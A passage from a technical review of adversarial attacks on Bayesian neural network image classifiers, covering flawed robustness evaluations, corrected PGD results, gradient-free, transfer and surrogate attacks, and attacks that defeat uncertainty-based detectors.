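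Small gradients alone are not enough to show whether this has happened. Carbone and colleagues showed that the components of the expected gradient shrink towards zero as the number of posterior samples grows, and that about 100 samples are enough to see it. The theorem predicts this shrinkage, but some would occur anyway because the mean of 100 gradients with unrelated directions is typically a tenth as long as one of them. Rounding errors can also produce tiny gradients.

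Carbone and colleagues also plotted accuracy against robustness for more than 1,000 networks. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones changed their output less under FGSM, while the trend was the opposite for ordinary networks. Variational networks behaved more like ordinary ones. The plots do not show which training method produces the most robust networks, because the study used a different $\epsilon$ for each method, chosen according to its average robustness.

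### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code and found two problems besides the expected gradient. One was numerical, because the trained networks produced very large scores before the softmax. If the score of one class exceeds that of another by 200, the other class has a probability of $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also exactly zero, so the attack's steps do not change the image. This happened for a large fraction of the samples. To fix this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack and then tested the resulting images on the unchanged network.

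The other problem was that the softmax was applied twice. Attack libraries written for ordinary networks take raw scores as input and apply the softmax themselves. A BNN has to average probabilities, so its output has already gone through a softmax, and the library then applies another. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest becomes 0.23 for the true class and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss that the attack tries to raise can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss has no upper limit. Feng and colleagues found this error in the code of all four papers they checked.

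With the corrections in place, the robust accuracy on MNIST fell sharply:

| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported figures are for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 15 PGD steps, while Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and, according to their appendix, $\epsilon=0.3$. Part of the drop therefore comes from a perturbation three times as large. Feng and colleagues also made all the corrections together, so their results don't show how much each error contributed. The re-evaluation does establish that the networks have no meaningful robustness at the $\epsilon$ most researchers use for MNIST.

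Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to BNN training that is meant to limit how strongly the layers amplify a change in the input. Their code had a different fault, in that the attack computed its gradient on a single randomly drawn network, although the defence averages over many. The code also set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, when it should be smaller than $\epsilon$. A step that large sends every pixel to the edge of the perturbation set each time, so the attack can only move between corners and never refines its result.

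Feng and colleagues attacked the mean of 20 samples instead and set the step size to a tenth of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.16$, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, robust accuracy on MNIST fell from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD. At $\epsilon=0.3$, accuracy under PGD was 0.04%. The results do not include a network trained without the penalty, so the penalty may still help slightly, but it clearly does not make the network robust.

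Similar errors may have inflated other results. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the expected gradient in the code for *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021). With these errors, HMC had a robust accuracy of 40% on FashionMNIST, but a correct attack would leave about 6%. Uchendu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues also reported in 2021 that larger variational networks were more robust than ordinary ones, but neither group released code that others could check.

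### Results by inference method

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs, because faulty experiments do not prove that BNNs are vulnerable. They used four inference methods and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction with 10 posterior samples per step. PGD took 40 steps. They then measured accuracy with 100 samples. In the table below, the networks for MNIST ($\epsilon=0.3$) and FashionMNIST ($\epsilon=0.1$) have four layers, while those for CIFAR-10 ($\epsilon=8/255$) are ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer image classifier. HMC required too much computation for the larger network.

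| Inference method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
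| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

On clean images, all of these networks are over 99% accurate on MNIST and over 92% on the other two datasets. Under PGD, they all fall below the 10% expected from random guessing. The ordinary network does slightly better than all the BNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

The FGSM results can be misleading because the attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, all three BNNs have higher robust accuracy than the ordinary network under FGSM, by up to 20 percentage points, and the BNN with function-space inference has the highest, but this advantage disappears under PGD. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary network has the highest robust accuracy under FGSM.

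These standard values of $\epsilon$ break every undefended network so thoroughly that they would hide a modest difference in robustness. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with smaller perturbations while varying the prior, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. They again found no marked advantage for BNNs. Robust accuracy at small $\epsilon$ depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed. Comparing one BNN with one ordinary network at a small $\epsilon$ is thus weak evidence that either type is more robust, since a different learning rate might reverse the order.

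The HMC result matters most for the theory, but it is also the least certain. The appendix describes a short HMC run on 10,000 MNIST images, with 100 discarded samples, 100 retained ones and 20 steps for each. Izmailov and colleagues took thousands of times as many steps per sample in their much larger experiment. The run in the appendix reached about 96% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the HMC network in the MNIST test, so the two networks may not be the same. In either case, the network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks would be more robust. The finding has independent support from Arno Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis, in which he compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and saw no difference in robustness.

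Feng and colleagues do not contest the theorem itself, but they doubt that the infinite limit explains how real BNNs behave.

### Rules for a sound evaluation

From these failures Feng and colleagues derived seven recommendations for testing BNNs:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a BNN this means attacking the loss of the average, at least when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is.
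2. Apply the softmax only once. If the model already outputs probabilities, remove the softmax from the attack's loss.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers but keep random components such as dropout switched on. During training, batch normalisation rescales each image using statistics of the whole batch. If it keeps doing so in a test, the batch can reveal which images are clean and which are not.
4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack. They should never vanish, and if they do, a numerical problem is likely.
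5. Increase $\epsilon$ and check that the model eventually breaks. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can always succeed, so a model that appears to survive very large perturbations probably has masked gradients. In that case, attack a single network with weights from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger benchmark such as AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that need no tuning by hand.
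7. Design the attack for everything the model does. If a BNN refuses to answer when it is uncertain, the attack has to target its uncertainty as well as its accuracy.

The random-noise control of Carbone and colleagues would make a useful eighth rule. It takes almost no compute, and a gradient attack that is less effective than random noise cannot be finding the worst perturbations.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

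The extended paper by Bortolussi and colleagues reports lower figures from new experiments. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and attacked them on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.1$. PGD left a robust accuracy of 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack gave nearly the same numbers. PGD now does more damage than FGSM in every case, as it should, so the most obvious sign of masking is gone.

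Bortolussi and colleagues still base their attacks on the expected gradient, here estimated from 50 samples, so the BNNs face a weaker attack than the ordinary network does. They also compare one network per method at a small $\epsilon$, where Feng's group found that training settings had large effects. The HMC network was less accurate even on clean images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network. The 53-point gap under PGD may be too large to be entirely an artefact, but only an attack on the loss of the averaged prediction could show how much of it is real. The paper does not address the criticism or cite Feng and colleagues, and its newest references date from 2023.

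In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) use a prior that gives the incoming weights of each neuron a shared variance budget. A Dirichlet distribution, which describes random ways to split a total, divides the budget among the weights. A larger share for one weight leaves less for the others, and most weights end up close to zero. The prior is mainly meant to make the network sparse and easier to interpret, but Arnstad and colleagues also report that such networks are relatively stable under attack.

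They tested this on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 features, using networks with 16 hidden neurons and samples from a variant of HMC. They counted outcomes as safe if the attack changed no labels and as unsafe if it changed all of them. With the best of the new priors, 76.1% of outcomes were safe and 2.9% were unsafe. With a Gaussian prior, 58.3% were safe and 14.7% were unsafe.

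Arnstad and colleagues used only FGSM, applying it to each of 100 posterior samples separately. This does not measure whether the BNN's decision is robust. The test may overstate the danger because each sampled network faces a perturbation made for it alone, whereas a real attacker has to find one perturbation that works against the averaged prediction. It may also understate the danger because a single gradient step misses many adversarial examples. Even the ranking of the priors is uncertain, because the ranking of inference methods changed between FGSM and PGD in Feng's tests.

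Some evidence suggests that the prior matters. Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that variational networks with narrow priors computed flatter functions and were more robust, but fitted the data less well. The sparse priors in the tumour experiment did not have this drawback. They reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the Gaussian prior, although this is a difference of only three patients out of 114. Running PGD on the averaged prediction would take little compute for networks of this size and would test the claim properly.

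Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, cite the results of Feng's group as evidence that Bayesian inference does not guarantee robustness, and they build protection into training or prediction. They treat the attacker's method as uncertain, so the defence can allow for a mixture of randomised attacks, such as one based on PGD and another on Carlini and Wagner's method.

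## Attacks that use only the model's outputs

Attacks that don't need gradients are designed for black-box attackers, who cannot compute them, but they are also a check on PGD. If such an attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, PGD's gradients are suspect.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes transfer attacks from query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on another model and hopes it also fools the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the target, up to a limit called the query budget. Query attacks are score-based if the target returns class probabilities and decision-based if it returns only a label. Score-based attacks are generally stronger, because the attacker can tell from the probabilities whether a change helped even when the label stays the same.

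In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) adapted three output-only attacks to BNNs. They expected gradient attacks to be unreliable against BNNs because of the vanishing-gradient theorem.

### Estimating the gradient by finite differences

A zeroth-order attack takes an image and its label and estimates the gradient one pixel at a time. The attacker raises pixel $j$ by a small step $h$, queries the BNN and computes the loss $\ell$, then does the same with the pixel lowered by $h$:

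$$\hat g_j=\frac{\ell(x+h\,e_j)-\ell(x-h\,e_j)}{2h}$$

Here $e_j$ is an image in which pixel $j$ is 1 and all others are 0. Once the attacker has an estimate for every pixel, FGSM or PGD uses these estimates in place of the true gradient to produce a perturbed image.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so estimating one gradient with two queries per pixel takes 1,568 queries. If the BNN averages over 100 posterior samples, each step of a PGD attack requires 156,800 forward passes, and a 40-step attack requires about 6.3 million. An attacker with access to the weights needs only 100 forward and 100 backward passes per step.

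The estimate is also noisy if the BNN draws new posterior samples for every query. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across posterior samples. Averaging over 100 samples reduces this to 0.03, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of 0.042. With $h=0.01$, the attacker divides this difference by 0.02, so the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the true slope is 0.01, the estimate has the right sign for only 50.2% of pixels, and an FGSM step based on it is hardly better than random noise.

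Most of this noise disappears if the BNN uses the same samples for both queries, because their deviations cancel in the subtraction. Only the variation between the samples' slopes remains. If those slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.01. An outside attacker cannot choose the samples, but an HMC network usually reuses a stored set. Dropout and variational networks usually draw fresh samples for each query. A larger $h$ also reduces the noise, though it gives a coarser estimate of the slope.

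Finite differences have the same rounding problem as the gradient attacks, because the estimated slope is zero when the loss rounds to zero in both queries.

### Training a surrogate

In another method, the attacker trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN. The attacker queries the BNN on every training image and uses the returned probabilities, instead of the original labels, as training targets. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on this surrogate and submits the resulting image to the BNN.

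Training a surrogate on the BNN's outputs for MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 60,000 queries, or 6 million network evaluations with 100 samples per query. The attacker can then use the surrogate to attack any number of images without further queries. However, the surrogate learns how the BNN behaves on clean images, and the BNN may behave differently on perturbed ones.

### A genetic search

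The genetic algorithm does not estimate a gradient at all. It starts from an image with a known class and improves a collection of perturbations over several generations:

1. **Population.** Generate $N$ random perturbations, each of which shifts every pixel by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
2. **Fitness.** Add each perturbation to the image, clip the pixels to the valid range and query the BNN. The fitness is $-\log\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the averaged probability of the correct class.
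3. **Tournament.** Draw two members at random and keep the fitter one as a parent. Repeat this $N$ times. On average, the best member fills about two of the $N$ places.
4. **Crossover.** Cut two parents at the same random row or column and swap the pieces, which gives two children.
5. **Mutation.** With a set probability, flip the sign of one random pixel in a child.

The children form the next population, and the search returns the fittest member of the last generation. Running a population of 50 for 100 generations, for example, takes 5,050 queries per image, about as many as three finite-difference gradient estimates.

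Noise in the BNN's answers does less harm here because the algorithm compares perturbations that differ in hundreds of pixels. If the loss is linear with slopes of 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.1$, two random perturbations typically differ in loss by 0.04, about as large as the noise in the example above. The losses at the two queries for a finite difference differ by only 0.0002.

### Results on MNIST and FashionMNIST

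Yuan and colleagues trained networks with HMC, Bayes by Backprop, SWAG and two other variational methods, VOGN and NoisyAdam. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 neurons, and the FashionMNIST networks had two layers of 512 to 2,048 neurons each. The attacks used 500 test images per dataset, with $\epsilon=0.1$ for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST, both smaller than the usual values.

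PGD barely affected the HMC networks on MNIST, leaving a robust accuracy of about 95%. The genetic attack found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. The surrogate attack was the second most effective, well ahead of PGD, while finite differences did about as well as PGD. Against SWAG, PGD alone reduced robust accuracy to about 10%.

On FashionMNIST, the genetic attack improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC networks. For the four cruder posterior approximations, PGD was the best attack and the genetic attack was slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the loss gradient becomes less informative as the approximate posterior gets closer to the exact one, so gradient attacks work best on crude approximations.

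### Why finite differences found so little

Bortolussi and colleagues also tested BNNs against a gradient-free attack and reached a more favourable conclusion. They ran ZOO, a finite-difference attack, on the most accurate networks from their large comparison. It affected HMC networks least and ordinary networks most, with variational networks in between. They suggested that a more accurate posterior may also protect against gradient-free attacks.

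The two studies conflict less than their conclusions imply. Of the three methods, Bortolussi and colleagues tried only finite differences, which was the weakest against the HMC networks of Yuan and colleagues. They also measured the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the test images, rather than robust accuracy. On this measure, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 counts as 0.35 although the prediction stays the same, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.45 counts as only 0.07 but can change the prediction. As in their FGSM comparison, they did not use the same $\epsilon$ for all training methods.

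The genetic attack did better than PGD, even though someone who knows the weights can do everything an outsider can. A gradient attack that does worse than a black-box attack is therefore either badly run or hindered by masked gradients. Both problems probably contributed here.

Yuan and colleagues ran PGD for only five iterations because each one averaged gradients over many posterior samples. With 100 samples, five iterations require 500 network gradients. Feng and colleagues found ten samples per step sufficient, which would have allowed 50 iterations with the same number of gradients. PGD also followed the expected gradient, whereas the genetic algorithm maximized the right target, the loss of the averaged prediction. The genetic search also starts from random shifts of $\pm\epsilon$. On MNIST, this kind of noise did more damage than PGD to the HMC network of Carbone and colleagues, so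 the search's first generation may already have beaten PGD.

Direct evidence of masking also comes from Gubri, Cordy and colleagues' *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They trained HMC and variational networks on MNIST with the code of Carbone and colleagues. They counted a gradient as vanished if its length was below $10^{-8}$, and compared single networks with the average of 15. All the networks below have one hidden layer of 512 neurons.

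| Training method | Vanished in single networks | Vanished after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Variational inference | 60.6% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary training | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 4.6% | 4.7% |

In the theorem, averaging makes the gradients vanish, but in the HMC network nearly all the vanishing happened before any averaging, and gradients also vanished in ordinary networks. Averaging made a clear difference only for variational inference. Even without averaging, variational networks on larger datasets had few vanished gradients, at 2.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.15% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

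The success of the genetic attack is therefore better evidence that PGD was failing than that BNNs need gradient-free attacks. The corrected PGD of Feng and colleagues later reduced the robust accuracy of HMC networks on MNIST to almost zero at $\epsilon=0.3$. Yuan and colleagues noted that their HMC networks still withstood the genetic attack better than ordinary networks usually withstand attacks. But accuracy under the genetic attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a genetic search can miss adversarial examples too.

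More recent query attacks mostly target ordinary networks. *GRAPE* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to attack non-Bayesian MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. This method fits a probabilistic model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. Tests of BNNs still tend to rely on gradients. Arce and colleagues, for example, evaluated variational BNNs in 2025 with one-step PGD, 50-step PGD and variants that target uncertainty. Running a modern query attack and corrected PGD on the same HMC network would show whether any gap between them remains.

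### Transfer attacks on BNNs

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, but it can fail because the target differs from the model used to create the attack, so it is a poor test of robustness. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported that BNNs were remarkably robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. However, they created all the adversarial images on an ordinary network and then tested the BNNs on them, so all the BNN results are transfer results, including those labelled white-box.

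The networks used the VGG-16 design, a 16-layer image classifier. One dataset contained traffic signs in 43 classes, and the other satellite images with or without an aircraft. The table gives accuracy under attack at a nominal $\epsilon$ of 0.10, with the range over six Bayesian variants.

| Attack | Signs, ordinary | Signs, BNNs | Aircraft, ordinary | Aircraft, BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.4% | 73–79% | 1.8% | 21–28% |
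| Momentum iterative method | 2.3% | 54–63% | 1.8% | 20–26% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 68–86% | 15.5% | 73–78% |
| SPSA | 3.3% | 4% | 49.7% | 60–67% |

The momentum method adds up gradients over successive steps, which tends to produce perturbations that transfer better. Square Attack uses random search, and SPSA estimates gradients from a few queries. Both are query attacks, but here too the queries went to the ordinary network.

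The comparison does not include a second ordinary network, trained separately, as another target. Such a network would probably have resisted many of these images too. In CIFAR-10 tests by Gubri and colleagues, adversarial images made on one ordinary VGG-16 fooled another only 38% of the time, at an $\epsilon$ of 4/255. A large gap can therefore arise without any Bayesian averaging, but the datasets and perturbation sizes differ, so this result does not show how much of the gap in the table comes from transfer.

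Some of the results also contradict the claim of robustness. Under PGD, the BNNs' accuracy on the two-class aircraft images was far below the 50% that guessing would give. The networks were more resistant to PGD on traffic signs, but those perturbations reached an average maximum pixel change of only 0.056, when 0.10 was allowed. The momentum method reached 0.092 and lowered accuracy further. SPSA broke all the networks on traffic signs, but with visible changes of 0.29, nearly three times the nominal limit.

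Transfer can also help an attacker who has the weights but runs into vanishing gradients. When Feng and colleagues used PGD to attack a dropout network that classifies cats and dogs, the gradients shrank. They therefore switched off dropout, attacked the resulting ordinary network, and started an attack on the BNN from those images, which reduced its accuracy to 2%.

### BNNs as surrogates

An attacker can also use a BNN as the surrogate when attacking an ordinary network. Gubri and colleagues argue that a BNN suits this role because it can represent the attacker's uncertainty about the target's weights. Those weights depend on random starting values and the random order of the training data, so even an attacker who has the data and the architecture cannot predict them. If training behaves roughly like drawing a sample from the posterior, the best guess is a perturbation that works on average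 over the posterior. If the architecture is also unknown, the attacker can average over several candidates, as Arce and colleagues propose for gray-box attacks on predictive distributions.

Gubri and colleagues sampled the surrogate's weights with cSGLD, the cyclical stochastic-gradient sampler in the table of vanished gradients. Each cycle raises the learning rate to reach a new region of weights, then lowers it and adds noise while collecting samples. The attack uses a different sample at each step, so it takes no more computation than an attack on a single network.

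On ImageNet, when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, an iterative attack on one ordinary surrogate fooled the target 57.8% of the time. With cSGLD this rose to 90.8%, slightly below the 92.8% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks, which took nearly three times as many training epochs as cSGLD. cSGLD also helped when no surrogate shared the target's architecture. Against a ResNet-50 target, success rose from 69.7% with one ordinary network per surrogate architecture to 92.2% with cSGLD.

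In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the weights of an already trained ResNet-18. They optionally fine-tuned the model so that its loss stayed low even for unfavourable nearby weights. The table gives average attack success against six other CIFAR-10 architectures at $\epsilon=4/255$.

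| Surrogate | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| With Gaussian noise on the weights | 36.2% | 57.4% |
| With noise and fine-tuning | 47.0% | 79.0% |
| With fine-tuning and SWAG | 50.7% | 83.4% |

Fine-tuning contributed more than the noise did, so much of the benefit may come from finding a region of weights where the loss is stable rather than from an accurate posterior. On ImageNet at $\epsilon=8/255$, the full method raised the attack success rate from 39% to 98% against VGG-19 and from 16% to 73% against Inception v3. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the approach by also randomly varying the surrogate's inputs.

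These attacks fool ordinary networks, but they can also help show whether a BNN's posterior samples have different weaknesses. Averaging over the samples protects the BNN only if they do. If one perturbation fools most samples from an approximate posterior and also fools separately trained networks, the samples and networks must share many weaknesses. However, the evidence comes from approximations that need little compute, and samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could be more varied.

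HMC was a very poor surrogate in the MNIST tests of Gubri and colleagues. At $\epsilon=0.1$, perturbations computed on the HMC network fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture only 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary surrogate. Masked gradients, which would make the perturbations ineffective against any target, are a more likely reason than a difference in weaknesses between HMC and ordinary networks. Yuan and colleagues attacked HMC networks through an ordinary surrogate trained to imitate them, and this worked considerably better than PGD on the HMC networks themselves.

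## Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Several groups tried to use a BNN's uncertainty to detect and reject adversarial inputs. To get past such a detector, an attacker must make the BNN both wrong and confident. Attackers can also target the uncertainty alone, for example to make a system reject ordinary inputs.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, where posterior samples should disagree. They ran each image through a dropout network $T=50$ times and measured the variance of the outputs $\hat y_t$:

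$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y_t\|^2-\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big\|^2$$

If all passes agree, $U$ is zero. The detector flags any image whose $U$ exceeds a threshold. The table gives the share of attacked images that had a higher $U$ than their originals.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
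| Iterative FGSM, continuing well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The third row shows the main objection to the method. An attack that stops at the first error leaves the image near a decision boundary, where the passes disagree. If the attack continues, it moves the image into a region where nearly all passes agree on the wrong class.

Feinman and colleagues combined $U$ with a second signal, the density of training images around the input in the network's last hidden layer. The density fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images in the third row, so it caught images that $U$ missed. The combined detector ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Because these figures include the density signal, they overstate what Bayesian uncertainty achieved alone.

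Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, also suggested that predictive entropy could reveal adversarial images, but said that much more research was needed. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack. But it behaved very similarly under random noise, and they tested only FGSM on MNIST.

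Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, examined which uncertainty measure best detects adversarial examples. An unaltered digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high predictive entropy. Its mutual information is low because the posterior samples give similarly uncertain predictions, so mutual information should cause fewer false alarms than entropy. Smith and Gal also showed that the variance $U$ is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why $U$ worked.

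They also noted that an attacker can limit the mutual information by lowering the predictive entropy, because mutual information can never exceed it. If the predictive entropy falls to 0.1 bits, the mutual information is at most 0.1 bits. Ordinary attacks on the label tend to lower the predictive entropy anyway, since they concentrate probability on a wrong class.

### Breaking the dropout detector

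Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods, including the dropout detector. On MNIST, it detected 96% of the images from two simple attacks, with a false alarm rate under 1%. It detected 75% of the images from their own stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

An initial attempt to evade the detector added $U$, a variance of probabilities, to the attack's objective. It failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The objective also included raw class scores, and no single weighting suited both terms.

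The second attempt left $U$ out. Carlini and Wagner fixed $K$ random dropout patterns, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks, and looked for one small perturbation that made all of these networks choose the same wrong class $t$. With $Z_j(x')_i$ as the raw score of class $i$ in network $j$, the attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

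Each term stops falling once network $j$ scores class $t$ above every other class by a margin of $\kappa$, so the search concentrates on the networks that have not reached this margin. If $K$ is large enough, networks with new dropout patterns will very probably predict $t$ too, and $U$ becomes small even though the attack does not explicitly target it. This method succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector did make the attack harder. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, close to the point where people would notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. Because the attacker cannot predict the dropout patterns, the perturbation has to work on unseen networks, which is about as hard as a transfer attack. On MNIST, perturbations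 computed on a network trained on different data also fooled the detector 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) reported adversarial examples that BNNs misclassify with no deviation in the uncertainty measures. Feng and colleagues describe this attack as targeting both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier.

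Smith and Gal had reported encouraging results on larger photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found faults in that code too, including the double softmax. The test included images with random noise, which a good detector should accept. The code clipped their pixels to between 0 and 1 although the values ran up to 255, so the noisy images looked much alike and had very low epistemic uncertainty. The detector accepted them easily, which inflated its score. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy.

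Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier from it, although not an efficient one. Feng and colleagues conclude that claims of reliable detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification.

Researchers still propose using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that the uncertainty for one image rose from 0.222 to 0.555 under FGSM at $\epsilon=0.05$. The tests used FGSM and PGD aimed at the label, so they do not show whether detection would work against an attacker who also lowers the uncertainty.

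### Scoring a system that can decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model can refuse some inputs. With predictive entropy $H$ and a threshold $\tau$, the model answers only when $H(\bar p(x))\le\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ raises the rejection rate $r$, and if the uncertainty is informative, accuracy on the remaining inputs rises.

Feng and colleagues summarise this with the average selective accuracy, the mean accuracy on the inputs that remain as $r$ goes from 0% to 99%. They test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If the BNN classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, accuracy starts at 50%, and random rejection keeps it there.

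At $r=0.5$, accuracy reaches 100% for a perfect detector, which rejects all the attacked images first, and falls to zero for the worst possible detector, which rejects all the clean images first. Feng and colleagues treat both paths as straight lines. The region under the falling line is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 0.5, so its area is 12.5%, and the perfect detector scores $100\%-12.5\%=87.5\%$.

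The exact curves bend, however, because the number of remaining images shrinks. After the perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the images, 50 of every remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 66.7% and not 75%. The exact limits are

$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr=0.5-0.5\ln 2\approx15.3\%$$

for the worst detector and $0.5+0.5\ln2\approx84.7\%$ for the perfect one. A score near 15% is therefore as bad as possible, while the published limit of 12.5% suggests that there is still some way to fall. Real scores can lie slightly outside the exact limits if the BNN makes mistakes on clean images or classifies some attacked ones correctly.

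### Flipping the label, then lowering the entropy

PGD+, which Feng and colleagues designed to attack such systems, has two stages. The first 40 steps apply ordinary PGD to the averaged prediction to move it away from the label the BNN gave the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. The next 40 steps start from the resulting image and lower the predictive entropy. The image stays within $\epsilon$ of the original throughout.

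PGD+ first puts a wrong class ahead, then lowers the entropy to make the BNN more certain of the error. The order matters because lowering the entropy usually strengthens whichever class is already ahead, so starting with it on the clean image would make the BNN more certain of the right answer. PGD+ worked better than 80 steps of attacking the label alone or 80 steps of optimizing a weighted sum of both goals.

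The table gives the average selective accuracy on test sets that are half clean and half attacked, with the same networks and $\epsilon$ values as in the accuracy tests.

| Dataset | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Mean-field variational | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space variational | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
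| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field variational | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field variational | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

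Detection seems to work well under FGSM, which explains some of the early optimism. PGD targets only the label but still defeats most of the detectors, as the longer iterative attack did in the data of Feinman and colleagues. The second stage of PGD+ makes the biggest difference for the two variational methods on MNIST.

HMC's 60.2% on MNIST is still better than random rejection, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that all methods fail is too strong. They say only that one would expect more accurate inference to do better. Gal and Smith's tests give this some independent support, since dropout also gave worse uncertainty estimates than HMC there. Gal and Smith also used the holes in dropout's uncertainty for an attack that needs no gradients.

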